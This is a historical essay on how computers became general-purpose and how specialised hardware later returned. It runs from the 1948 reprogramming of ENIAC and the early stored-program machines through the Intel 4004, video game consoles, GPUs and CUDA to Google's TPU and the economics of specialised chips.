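Engineers fitted the converter on 15 March 1948. Nicholas Metropolis, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, began setting up the instructions two weeks later and had 79 of them in place by 6 April. The nuclear simulation started on 17 April, but the machine kept failing until Metropolis slowed its clock from 100,000 pulses a second to 60,000. The machine finished the simulation on 10 May.

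### What the conversion gained and cost

Clippinger expected that users could change problems in an hour instead of a day. He also estimated that programs could be four times as long, because the function tables had room for 1,800 codes, while the old system had 450 controls. He hoped that physicists with no computer experience could write their own programs.

The conversion made ENIAC slower. An addition had taken 200 microseconds and now took 1,200 at the same clock rate. Multiplication slowed less, from 14 of the machine's basic cycles to 20. ENIAC also lost the ability to do several operations at once, which the old wiring had allowed.

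Whether this was a good trade depended on how long each problem ran. If changing problems took eight hours under the old system and one hour under the new, and calculation became six times slower, a job with one hour of calculation under the old system would go from nine hours to seven, including set-up. A job with ten hours of calculation would go from 18 hours to 61. The two systems would break even at 1 hour 24 minutes of calculation under the old system, so the original ENIAC was still better for long, repetitive jobs such as firing tables.

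In practice the loss was often smaller than this, because ENIAC spent much of its time on work other than calculation. Eckert and colleagues describe an airflow problem that needed five minutes of calculation and 20 minutes to punch the results on cards. Even if the calculation had become six times slower, the total time would only have doubled, from 25 minutes to 50. Clippinger also reports that an average run lasted only a few hours before something failed, and that the staff spent about half the machine's time testing it. The new codes made testing easier because an operator could keep a test program ready on one of the function tables.

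A 1952 Army survey, quoted in The Shape of Code's *A 1948 viewpoint on developer vs. computer time* (2018), found that the advantages of ENIAC's new codes "far outweighed" running several times slower. By that August, the machine had handled about 75 problems with them. In February 1949 an Army official ordered the staff to restore the old wiring temporarily for ballistics work, but von Neumann objected and the staff ignored the order. Clippinger later remembered that they did change the machine back at some point, but Haigh and colleagues found no sign of this in the operating log, which they could follow until August 1949.

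### EDVAC, the Manchester Baby and EDSAC

ENIAC's designers started planning a better machine, EDVAC, before they had finished ENIAC. Von Neumann set out EDVAC's logic in 1945 in "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC". EDVAC's main advantage was its memory. ENIAC used about 11,000 of its vacuum tubes to hold just 200 digits of changeable data. In early 1944 Eckert and Mauchly found a way to store numbers as sound pulses travelling through mercury, which made it practical to build about a hundred times as much fast memory.

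With that much memory, a computer could hold its instructions electronically as well as its data. Users would no longer have to set cables and knobs, and the machine could fetch each instruction as fast as it could carry it out. Eckert added that keeping instructions and data in one memory spared designers from guessing how much space each would need.

This design also let a program change its own instructions. To add up a hundred numbers, a program could repeat a single "add" instruction, increasing the address in it by one each time to fetch the next number. Von Neumann's design allowed programs to change addresses but not to overwrite instructions completely. Later designers dropped that restriction. They also added conditional jump instructions and ways to vary an address without rewriting the instruction, so ordinary programs had less need to alter themselves.

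The more general design needed far less hardware. EDVAC-type machines replaced ENIAC's many adding circuits with one, and used short programs for jobs that had required special units. EDSAC, at Cambridge University, had about 3,000 tubes, and the Manchester Mark 1 had about 1,300. Koren and Shpitalni found the opposite with machine tools, where generality makes the equipment more expensive. Doing one operation at a time was slower, but electronic parts were so fast that the designers could accept the delay.

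The first of these machines to run was the Manchester Baby, on 21 June 1948. Manchester University built it to test a memory that stored data on the screen of a cathode ray tube. It had no instruction for addition, so programs had to add by combining subtraction with a change of sign. The Baby never solved a practical problem, and its builders soon reused its parts in the Mark 1. EDSAC ran its first programs on 6 May 1949 and stayed in service until 1958.

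| | ENIAC, 1945 | ENIAC, 1948 | Manchester Baby, 1948 | EDSAC, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How users entered a program | cables and switches | knobs on function tables | switches | paper tape |
| Longest program, in instructions | no single limit | about 1,460 | 32 | 512 |
| Time for one addition, in microseconds | 200 | 1,200 | 2,880 | 1,500 |

The limits for the Baby and EDSAC are upper bounds, because data took up part of the same memory. The 1948 nuclear simulation had over 800 instructions, so it would not have fitted into EDSAC without heavy editing. According to Haigh and colleagues, the converted ENIAC was the only computer doing useful work with programs of the new kind from April 1948 until early 1950.

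Changing programs was much quicker on EDSAC, however. Its tape reader handled six or seven characters a second. If each instruction needed at least four characters, a program that filled the memory would have loaded in a little over five minutes, compared with the hour that Clippinger expected it would take to set ENIAC's knobs.

### Was the stored program one invention?

Many histories treat the "stored-program concept" as the dividing line between modern computers and everything earlier, but the phrase came later than the machines. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), could not find it in any publication of the 1940s, and von Neumann's report never uses the word "program". Their earliest example is from a team at IBM in 1949. The team had connected a new memory to a calculator that already had a plugboard for up to 60 instructions, and needed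 a name for the programs in the memory.

Historians revived the phrase in the 1970s, when they were arguing about which computer came first. When the historian Doron Swade asked experts why the stored program was so important, they all agreed that it was but gave him different reasons. Haigh and colleagues think this is because the phrase covers three sets of ideas from the 1945 report:

- A style of programming, in which the computer automatically follows a sequence of coded instructions from numbered places in memory, and a program can jump to another place or change which data an instruction uses.
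- An arrangement of the machine, known as the von Neumann architecture, with separate sections for memory, arithmetic and control that carry out one operation at a time.
- A choice of hardware, with a large electronic memory, binary numbers and as few components as possible.

Builders in the 1940s did not always adopt the hardware, architecture and programming style together. The converted ENIAC used the programming style but kept its bulky decimal hardware, and only imitated the architecture. Andrew Booth's ARC, in Britain, had the programming style and the architecture but used relays. Turing's design for a computer called the ACE followed the hardware and much of the architecture, but used a very different form of instruction. By the mid-1950s most computers had all three. Transistors and new kinds of memory then made the hardware obsolete, and parallel processing gradually changed the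 architecture, but the programming style has lasted.

This account of how the machines differed is convincing, but it may understate the importance of rewritable program memory. A computer that can write to its own program memory can run software that manages other programs. It can also load its next program without anyone turning knobs, which was another large reduction in the work of switching programs. Haigh and colleagues acknowledge that the converted ENIAC could not load programs this way, although it could follow instructions directly from punched cards. They give rewritable memory less weight because they are mainly interested in how people wrote programs in the 1940s.

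The invention of the general-purpose computer therefore has no single date. The Harvard Mark I made it easy to change programs in 1944, ENIAC brought electronic speed to a wide range of problems in 1945, and the two advances were combined in 1948. The conversion of ENIAC is still one of the clearest cases of a machine becoming much more general in a short time. Adding the converter cut the set-up time on the same hardware from a day to about an hour. Installing the new instructions took weeks, after about a year of planning.

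### A break in the cost of computing

Nordhaus collected data on the speed and cost of 253 calculating devices, from people with pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. He counts a person as one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. The table gives the median for each period, with costs in 2006 dollars.

| Period | Computing power | Cost per million units |
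|---|---|---|
| Manual calculation | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–39 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | $0.76 |
| 1960–69 | 2,920,000 | $0.03 |

(Nordhaus's table prints $76.40 for the 1950s, but the growth rates he calculates from it only make sense if the figure is $0.76.)

Progress before the war was slow. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in a century. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus added columns of 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120.

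Nordhaus's best estimate for the change in trend is 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. Until 1945 the cost of computing fell by about 0.6% a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. Over the next ten years it fell by 36% a year (a logarithmic rate of 45%), halving about every year and a half. The decline continued afterwards at varying speeds. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that, in the 2001 data, performance improved by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80% a year after 1980.

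These rates describe a change of slope. Nordhaus's method fits a series of straight lines that have to meet at the break, so it can't detect a sudden step. We can test for one roughly by applying AI Impacts' formula for trends that grow by a constant percentage to the medians. From the late nineteenth century to 1900–39, computing power grew by 2.4% a year. At that rate, the rise from 18 units to 1,670 would have taken 189 years. It took about 24, so the machines of the 1940s were some 165 years ahead of trend. The fall in cost from $92 to $26 was about 92 years ahead of trend. If the earlier trend starts with manual calculation instead, these leads shrink to about 90 years for power and 33 for cost.

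The jump in power is much more certain than the drop in cost. Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945, and estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three. An error that large could explain most of the less than fourfold drop in cost in the 1940s, but not the ninetyfold rise in power. The much faster decline in cost after the war is not in doubt.

This break also does not measure how much more general computers became. Nordhaus's figures for early machines rely mostly on addition and multiplication, and he notes that later computers could do many things the older ones couldn't. Most of the initial gain in speed came from replacing moving parts with vacuum tubes. ENIAC had that gain in 1945, when its users still rewired it for every problem, and the 1948 conversion made it slower. Generality mattered more afterward, because it let each improvement in electronics help with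 every kind of calculation.

### Tabulators and analogue machines after 1950

Adoption was much slower than the invention or the fall in cost. Even the nuclear simulation on ENIAC depended on ordinary punched-card equipment to sort the cards between runs. In 1951 two IBM employees presented a calculator that took its instructions from cards, and argued that it was more flexible than a stored-program computer, whose small memory usually kept programs short.

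Offices had little reason to adopt computers quickly. A company that ran the same payroll every week gained little from being able to switch to a new problem in minutes, and it already had trained staff and drawers full of punched cards. IBM made the change easier with its 1401 computer of 1959, which used the same cards as the older equipment. More than 10,000 1401s were in use by the mid-1960s. But IBM kept selling the 407, a tabulator introduced in 1949, until 1976.

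Analogue computers lasted for a different reason, which was their speed in simulating aircraft, missiles and industrial processes. Electronic versions replaced Bush's shafts and discs with amplifier circuits that all worked at once, so an engineer could turn a dial and immediately see the effect on a simulated flight. A digital computer had to work through the same equations one step at a time, and for many years it was too slow to keep up with the events being simulated. Some laboratories joined the two kinds of machine so that the digital computer could handle the logic and precise arithmetic. Analogue machines remained in use for simulation into the 1970s, about thirty years after ENIAC's designers had pointed out their limits.

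## The microprocessor and the replacement of fixed circuits

In the 1960s computers were too big and expensive to build into a calculator, a petrol pump or a toy, so makers of electronic products used circuits wired for one job. The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, made it cheap enough to replace many of those circuits with programs.

One of the first microprocessors came out of an order for calculator parts. In April 1969 the Japanese calculator firm Busicom asked Intel, a memory-chip company less than a year old, to make a set of custom chips. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics* puts the number at twelve, while *History of 4004*, by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, counts seven types. Each chip had its own function, such as reading the keyboard or running the printer.

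Ted Hoff, whom Intel had assigned only to help the visiting Japanese engineers, thought the design too complicated. He recalled in an interview for the Computer History Museum, *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions to the Intel 4004* (2006), that the 40-pin cases it needed cost about $5 each, while Intel aimed to sell a finished chip for about $6. Intel also had only a handful of chip designers.

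Hoff proposed four chips instead: a processor, a memory for the program, a memory for data, and a simple chip that added output lines. Programs would take over the work of the keyboard, display and printer chips. The processor had time for this because a calculator does little calculating while someone is pressing keys or the printer is running. Busicom's managers chose Hoff's design in October 1969, and Federico Faggin turned it into working chips by early 1971. Intel announced the processor, the 4004, that November.

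### A smaller step than it looks

Busicom's own planned design was already programmable, although Intel contrasts the 4004 with earlier chips, whose logic was part of their physical design. According to Faggin and colleagues, the firm had since 1968 sold calculators that ran from a stored program, and wanted to use one set of chips in several models by changing the program.

The two designs differed mainly in their instructions. Busicom's were specific to calculators, and a single instruction could add two 16-digit numbers. The 4004 added one digit at a time, so it was a much simpler processor but needed longer programs. Hoff's colleague Stan Mazor won over the Busicom engineers partly by writing a 20-byte program that made the 4004 carry out calculator instructions like theirs. This was a small commercial use of Turing's idea that one machine can imitate another.

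The 4004 was not a leap in chipmaking either. It had about 2,300 transistors, and the chips in Busicom's rival design averaged more than 2,000. Mazor (1995), in *The History of the Microcomputer*, explains that a conventional processor would have needed about ten times as many transistors as a chip could then hold. He and Hoff made theirs fit by reducing its speed, its memory and the size of the numbers it handled. Mazor thinks this put them ten years ahead of schedule. Seven years seems closer, because Intel's 8086 arrived in 1978. It had about 30,000 transistors and handled 16 bits at a time, like the minicomputers of the day.

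### What programmability gained and cost

The microprocessor's main benefit was that it reduced design work. Intel's president, Robert Noyce, remembered an earlier discussion at Fairchild Semiconductor about what would happen if every product needed its own complex chips. The industry would have to design ten circuits a day, when designing one took a year. With a programmable chip, engineers could design the hardware once and write a new program for each product.

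Hoff's own group soon benefited from this. It built a device for loading programs into Intel's memory chips, first using fixed logic, which took a long time to debug, and then using a 4004. When Intel changed the memory chip, the group reprogrammed the 4004 version in about a day.

The 4004 was slow, however. Hoff put its price at $20 or $30, and estimated that about $100 of standard logic chips would make a processor 10 to 100 times faster. The calculator did not need that speed. At the clock rate Intel first planned, the 4004 would have added two 16-digit numbers in about 1.3 milliseconds, too fast for the user to notice a delay.

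Busicom was buying fixed circuits at the same time. *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997) describes how the company hired another American firm, Mostek, to make chips for the small-business calculators that its Osaka factory produced in high volume. By 1970 one of these calculators ran on a single hard-wired chip. The 4004 calculator used ten chips, but its chip set also went into Busicom's billing machines, cash registers and bank teller machines. Hoff doubted that this generality helped Busicom much, apart from letting it order fewer designs in larger quantities.

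### When a custom chip pays

A custom chip costs more to design but can cost less per copy. The volume at which the two approaches cost the same is:

*break-even volume = extra design cost of the custom chip ÷ extra unit cost of the programmable one*

Perry and Wallich (1983) report in *Design case history* that each custom game chip at the video-game company Atari took a year or more and over $100,000 to develop. According to *Inside the Atari 2600*, Atari later negotiated a price of $12 a pair for a processor and its companion chip. Suppose that each copy of a custom chip costs $6 and that writing a program for the processor costs $20,000. The custom chip then costs $80,000 more to develop but saves $6 a unit, so the two options break even at about 13,300 units.

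| Units made | Custom chip: total cost | per unit | Programmable chips: total cost | per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $106,000 | $106 | $32,000 | $32 |
| 13,333 | $180,000 | $13.50 | $180,000 | $13.50 |
| 100,000 | $700,000 | $7 | $1,220,000 | $12.20 |

The result depends heavily on the price of processors. If the programmable chips cost $100, the break-even point falls to about 850 units, and if they cost $7, it rises to 80,000. Cheaper processors therefore widened the range of products that could use them, even when the processors could do nothing new. Mazor himself estimates that in the early 1970s a custom chip needed sales of around 100,000 systems to pay for itself, and he thinks calculators were the only commercial product to sell in such numbers.

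Which chip is cheaper depends on how many different products a company makes, as well as on volume. The custom chip is cheaper for a company that makes 100,000 units of one product. If a company instead makes ten products and sells 10,000 of each, custom chips cost $1.6 million in total and programmable ones cost $1.4 million.

The same calculation can favour custom hardware when volumes are large enough, which is one reason some computing later moved back to specialised chips. Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* describes a disposable wearable device for which a custom chip would cost $5.3 million to design and $2.30 per unit, against $7.56 per unit for off-the-shelf parts. The custom chip becomes cheaper overall after about a million units.

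### Finding uses for the 4004

Until May 1971, only Busicom had rights to the 4004, so by contract it was a calculator part. When falling calculator prices forced Busicom to ask for cheaper chips, Intel obtained the right to sell them for other purposes. According to Intel, Noyce returned Busicom's $60,000 development payment, although Hoff doubted that Busicom had ever paid it.

Intel's marketing staff weren't keen on the 4004. One of them argued that the world bought only 20,000 minicomputers, that a latecomer might win 10% of those sales, and that 2,000 computers were not worth the trouble. But minicomputers were the wrong comparison, because most customers would use the 4004 to replace fixed circuits in products such as digital scales, petrol pumps, lifts and traffic lights.

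Those customers were used to designing circuits and now had to learn to write programs. For a while, according to Aspray, Intel spent more on printing and posting manuals than it earned from microprocessors. As late as 1975, its catalogue had two pages headed "Why use a Microcomputer?", according to *Recollections of Early Chip Development at Intel*. But microprocessors had already made up about 30% of Intel's sales in 1974.

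Even the microprocessor's inventors did not foresee one of its largest uses, the home computer. Mazor recalled that they could not see why anyone would want a computer at home. Hoff reasoned that since printers and disk drives cost thousands of dollars, it made no sense to give up most of the speed to save $70 on the processor.

### Video games

The first home video games had no programs. Magnavox's Odyssey, which went on sale in 1972, was built from simple electronic parts, and Atari's home version of Pong, introduced for Christmas 1975, used a custom chip. Baer, whose designs Magnavox had licensed, estimated in *Television Games* that Americans had bought three to four million home television games by the end of 1976.

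Arcade games changed first, and one was built both with and without a microprocessor. Western Gun, a Japanese game about two duelling cowboys, used simple integrated circuits. The Strong National Museum of Play's *Arcade game:Gun Fight* credits Dave Nutting, a consultant to the American firm Midway, with improving it by using a microprocessor. Midway released his version as Gun Fight in November 1975, and The Franklin Institute's *From Transistors to Microprocessors* calls it the first commercial arcade game with a microprocessor, an Intel 8080. Players could still play only one game on the machine, but the manufacturer could now base its next game on the same chip, as the makers of Space Invaders did.

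Decuir (2015) explains in *Atari Video Computer System* that Atari could make home games either by designing a new chip for each one or by building one programmable console. Custom chips took so long to develop that players might have forgotten an arcade game before its home version was ready. A programmable console needed a processor, but in 1975 most processors cost $100 or more, according to Perry and Wallich, which was too expensive for a toy. That September MOS Technology announced a much cheaper one, the 6502, and Atari based its console on a cut-down version.

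Fairchild's Channel F went on sale first, in late 1976, and RCA's console followed in early 1977. Both used plug-in game cartridges. Atari released its Video Computer System (VCS) in September 1977 at $199.

New Pong-type consoles had quickly declined and nearly disappeared by 1978, according to When It Was Cool's *Pixel Logic Video Game History*, an enthusiast's history, though nobody knows the exact sales. Programmable consoles did not immediately replace them. Atari built 800,000 VCS machines in 1978 but had 300,000 left over, and it lost money in both 1977 and 1978. Players had probably tired of Pong before most of them were ready to buy a replacement.

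Sales of the VCS recovered with a home version of Space Invaders. Atari sold 1 million consoles in 1979 and 2 million in 1980, according to *Of Game Consoles, Home Computers, and Personal Computers* (2012). Estimates of its total sales by 1983 range from 12 million to nearly 20 million. The Apple II, a much more versatile computer, did not reach 1 million sales until 1983. Most households that wanted a programmable machine evidently preferred a cheap one that only played games.

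Atari's designers planned the VCS around two arcade games, Tank and Jet Fighter, with Pong as an extra, and expected it to sell for two or three years. By 1983, more than 200 cartridges existed for it. Memory was so expensive that the console could not store a whole picture, so its processor drew the screen one or two lines at a time. This made programming very hard, but it let programmers change objects partway down the screen and produce effects the designers had never considered.

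Chess is the best example. Atari's engineers complained when the marketing department put a chess piece on the box, because they were sure the VCS could not play it. Larry Wagner then spent two years writing a program that could. Bob Whitehead worked out how to fit eight pieces across the screen, two more than the hardware could normally display, by drawing half of them on alternate lines. While the console computed its move, it had no time to draw the board, so the screen filled with random colours.

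### Word processors

Dedicated word processors lasted longer than Pong consoles. In 1976 the American company Wang Laboratories released a successful system that let typists correct text on screen before printing it. Offices bought these machines for one job, and the makers supplied the keyboard, software, printer and training together.

Many of these machines already had general-purpose processors. Mazor points out that IBM chose Intel's chips for both a word processor and its personal computer. The word processor, the Displaywriter of 1980, cost $7,895 with a printer. A year later, IBM's personal computer cost about $4,500 with two disk drives and a printer. Word-processing software such as WordStar or WordPerfect added about $500, and the computer could also run a spreadsheet.

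The personal computer was not better for typing than a dedicated word processor. WordStar users had to memorise key combinations for commands that had their own labelled keys on a dedicated machine, and offices had already trained their typists on Wang's system. Wang's revenue kept growing for several years after 1981, to about $3 billion a year in the late 1980s. It then fell quickly, and the company filed for bankruptcy in August 1992. Wang also sold minicomputers, which were losing customers to personal computers too, so its accounts are only a rough guide to the market for word processors. The replacement took about a decade and depended more on price and software than on any new kind of processor.

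### General-purpose chips in single-purpose products

Personal computers use only a small share of the world's processors. In 1996 Faggin and colleagues put personal computer sales at tens of millions a year. Meanwhile, manufacturers were producing a few billion microcontrollers, which combine a processor, memory and connections on one chip, for products such as microwave ovens, keyboards and mobile phones. More than half of the microcontrollers made in 1995 were 4-bit devices about as capable as the 4004 and its companion chips.

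Whether the microprocessor made machines general-purpose depends on who is using it. An engineer can put the same chip into a lift or a set of scales by writing a different program, but the owner of the scales usually can't change that program. In Busicom's calculator, the factory fixed the program permanently in the metal pattern of the memory chips. Small electric motors also ended up general-purpose mainly for appliance makers.

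By this standard the VCS was more general than a microwave oven, because its owner could change the program by changing the cartridge, but it was still mainly a games machine. A personal computer is more general still, because its owner can write programs as well as buy them, though all three machines can contain much the same kind of processor.

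## Graphics chips, and the return of specialised hardware

Microprocessors let engineers replace fixed circuits with programs, but designers have also moved work from programs into special-purpose circuits. T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described work moving in both directions in their 1968 paper "On the Design of Display Processors". While designing hardware to draw pictures on a computer's screen, they found that each improvement made it more like another computer.

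### The display-processor cycle

Computer displays of the early 1960s could only plot points. A program on the IBM 704 gave the screen a horizontal and a vertical position, and a dot appeared there briefly. Each dot took 140 microseconds, and the picture faded unless the program kept redrawing it. A program that redrew its picture 30 times a second could plot about 240 dots, which left no time for other computation.

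To relieve the main processor, designers built a display circuit that repeatedly read a list of points from memory and plotted them. They then let the circuit jump to another list, so a program could change part of a picture without copying the rest. It could also use one list in several places, so memory had to hold the points of a letter A only once. With arithmetic and conditional steps, it could calculate the points of a line. By then it was a general-purpose computer, and calculation took up so much of its time that it needed a separate, simple circuit to keep the dots on the screen.

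Myer and Sutherland called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation" and repeated it for a long time before they stopped. Each step made sense by itself. A special-purpose circuit saves the main processor work, but every feature that makes the circuit more useful also makes it more general. Eventually a simpler circuit can again do the basic job more cheaply.

### From fixed stages to identical processors

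A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws three-dimensional scenes, which games build out of triangles. It calculates where each triangle's corners fall on the screen and how brightly they are lit, finds the pixels that the triangle covers, and gives each pixel a colour. The colour often comes from a texture, a stored image such as a brick pattern that the game stretches over the triangle.

ACM SIGGRAPH's *50 Years in a Blink of the Eye* (2023) calls Nvidia's GeForce 256, released in late 1999, the first commercially available GPU. A game could supply it with different triangles, lights and textures, but could not change the graphics calculations built into its circuits.

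Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008), who worked at Nvidia, trace how this changed. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let programmers write small programs, called shaders, to process the corners of triangles. In 2002 the Radeon 9700, from the rival firm ATI, let them write programs to process pixels. Game makers could now invent effects that the chips' designers had not built in.

Corners and pixels still had separate processors, so one kind could sit idle while the other was overloaded. Suppose a chip has 8 processors for corners and 24 for pixels, all equally fast, and 60% of the work in a scene is on corners. Thirty-two processors that could each do either job would finish that scene in less than half the time. The Xbox 360 games console had an early chip of this kind in 2005. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 brought the design to personal computers in 2006, with 128 identical processors.

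GPUs therefore became more general to improve graphics. Generality kept more of the chip in use, although it usually makes a machine slower at its original task.

### Disguising a problem as a picture

A pixel program could do arithmetic on any numbers, whether or not they stood for colours. Scientists began using graphics cards for other calculations, and Owens, Luebke and colleagues (2007), in *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware*, reviewed their techniques. The cards accepted only drawing commands, so a scientist had to present each problem as a picture. Adding two lists of a million numbers took four steps:

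1. Store each list as a texture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with the numbers in place of colours.
2. Write a pixel program that reads the value at its own position in both textures and gives their sum as the pixel's colour.
3. Tell the card to draw a rectangle of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which makes it run the program once for each pixel.
4. Send the picture to memory instead of the screen, and read its colours back as the million sums.

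In a longer calculation, the picture from one round became a texture for the next.

A pixel program could read from anywhere in a texture, which *The Graphic Pipeline and GPU Architecture* describes as very handy for adapting general algorithms, but it could write only to its own pixel. A 2005 NVIDIA programming guide calls reading from any location "gather" and writing to any location "scatter".

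The lack of scatter made some simple jobs awkward. To count how many of a million people are each age from 0 to 99, an ordinary program reads each record once and adds 1 to the total for that age. A pixel program could not do this, because it could not choose which total to write to. The simplest alternative was to give each age a pixel and have its program go through all the records and count the matches, which meant 100 million reads instead of one million.

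The tools were also poor. According to Lawlor's *GPGPU*, pixel programs in 2002 required "nasty, unportable and very low-level code" that worked with only one manufacturer's cards. The Radeon 9700 calculated pixels to about five significant digits, which is plenty for a colour but not enough for much scientific work.

Nvidia's CUDA, a programming system introduced in 2006 and released in 2007, let programmers use a GPU without disguising their work as graphics. A programmer writes a function in a version of the C language and says how many copies to run, and the GPU runs thousands of them at once. Each copy can write anywhere in the card's main memory, so counting ages no longer takes a hundred passes over the records. Developers soon used CUDA for chemistry, sorting, searching and simulating physics.

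The GPU thus went from fixed stages to general programming in about eight years. Gamers paid for most of the steps, since programmable stages and identical processors both improved games. CUDA was a larger change for scientists, but it depended on processors that Nvidia had already built for graphics.

Myer and Sutherland's cycle suggests that this power should then have moved back into the main processor. The programmer Rob Pike pointed out on a Unix history mailing list that it had not. Norman Wilson, who looked after machines full of graphics cards for computer-science courses, replied that people were instead finding ways to do general-purpose computing on the cards. He wondered when someone would add storage and network connections to the cards and try to run Windows on them.

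### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

The most important new use for GPUs was neural networks, AI programs that spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 cores of ordinary central processors (CPUs) to train a network that recognised cats. *The Hardware Lottery* recounts that another team did the same task a year later with a few GPUs.

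A chip built for one task could save much more energy. Lee, Richardson and colleagues (2011) found that a general-purpose chip with four processors used 500 times as much energy as a custom chip to compress high-definition video. Broadly useful improvements, such as units that apply one instruction to several numbers at once, reduced this to 50 times.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains why Google built a specialised chip for neural networks. The company had considered special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could use it already ran almost free on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It designed and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. The first version only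 ran networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs to train them.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training, and adds up the results. The TPU does this in a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits, each holding one weight. The inputs enter at the left and move one circuit to the right at each tick of the chip's clock. Each circuit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the circuit above, and passes the new total down. One read from memory supplies an input for 256 multiplications, which saves a lot of energy because reading memory uses much more energy than arithmetic. Each of the 65,536 circuits does two operations per tick, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second, so the chip's peak speed is about 92 trillion operations a second.

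The designers also saved energy by using 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying two of them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. The designers left out the circuits that general-purpose processors use to predict what a program will do next, so control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using at the same time. They ran six networks, which represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres.

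| Relative to the CPU | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, average of the six networks | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Speed per chip, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Speed on its worst network | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Speed on its best network | 2.7 | 71 |
| Work per watt, including the host server | 1.2–2.1 | 17–34 |
| Work per watt, excluding the host server | 1.7–2.9 | 41–83 |

The TPU's worst result was on a network for processing sequences such as sentences, where it spent most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

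Some of the conditions favoured the TPU. The CPU used floating-point numbers, and Jouppi and colleagues estimate that using 8-bit arithmetic on it could have reduced the TPU's lead in work per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24. Google also required answers within seven milliseconds on one network, which held the GPU to 37% of its top speed. Work that could wait would not face that limit. Nvidia's later P40 had about half the TPU's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, though the TPU's designers replied that they could triple their chip's speed with the K80's type of memory. Even a twelvefold lead is large, and Google had enough neural-network work to keep the chips useful.

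### Matrix units and the AI chips of 2026

GPU makers adopted the same idea. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had 640 "tensor cores", each of which multiplies four-by-four matrices. They gave the chip a peak of about 125 trillion operations a second on matrices, eight times its speed in ordinary single-precision arithmetic. This was another turn of the display-processor cycle, because a graphics chip that had become general-purpose now had specialised units of its own.

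Google's chips meanwhile became more general. The second TPU, also from 2017, could train networks as well as run them. Loukides (2022), in *The General Purpose Pendulum*, suggested that the custom chips Google and Amazon had built for their data centres might end a seventy-year trend towards general-purpose computing. But these chips have not replaced GPUs. In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic was using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and all three lines remain in use in 2026.

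People disagree about whether a GPU is still specialised. Loukides considers it specialised hardware, though much less so than the vector processors that came before it. In 2025, Jon Peddie, who writes about the graphics industry, said GPUs had evolved into "universal compute engines".

### The economics of leaving general-purpose chips

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) count GPUs as specialised and argue that computing is losing its general-purpose character. They mean that users will stop sharing one kind of processor whose improvements benefit everyone, not that computers will become unable to do some calculations.

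For decades, CPU sales paid for research that made CPUs better and cheaper, which attracted more buyers and funded more research. Thompson and Spanuth think the same process now works in reverse. As CPUs improve more slowly, owners replace them less often and some move to specialised chips. Chipmakers then have less money to spend on improving CPUs, which encourages more users to switch.

A user choosing between the two kinds of chip has to consider how fast the general-purpose one is improving. A specialised chip stays at the same speed until its owner replaces it, and it usually costs more. In simplified form, it is the better purchase if:

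*s × T > ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln(1 + r)*

*s* is how many times as fast the specialised chip is at the start, and *r* is the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips. The price of one specialised chip would keep the user supplied with up-to-date general-purpose chips for *T* years. The left side is the work the specialised chip does in that time, and the right side is the work done by the general-purpose chips. If *T* is five years, the specialised chip has to start out 3.1 times as fast when general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, but only 1.2 times as fast when they improve by 8%.

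As with custom chips for calculators and video games, the buyer must also buy enough units to spread the design cost. In a later version of the argument, Thompson and Spanuth estimated how many chips would justify that cost.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
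| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

How much speed a specialised chip adds depends on the calculation. The gain is largest when many steps can run at once, the steps are predictable, data rarely has to be fetched from memory, and approximate numbers are good enough. Neural networks meet these conditions well. A specialised chip for databases would gain little, despite the huge market, because databases don't meet them. For scientists with unusual calculations, a specialised chip might be much faster, but too few people may need the same one. Cloud companies can help by buying specialised chips and renting them to many small users.

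There is strong evidence that CPU improvement has slowed. CPU speed on a standard set of test programs rose by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in the early 2000s and by less than 10% a year after 2008. Costs rose at the same time. A new factory for advanced chips cost about $7 billion, and only three of the 25 companies making the most advanced chips around 2000 were still investing enough to keep up.

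Thompson and Spanuth also found that, among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, calculations per watt improved almost five times as fast in machines with specialised processors as in those with CPUs alone. In 2018, for the first time, newly listed machines got more of their performance from specialised processors than from CPUs. But supercomputers mostly run large, predictable calculations, so they are likely to specialise sooner than office computers.

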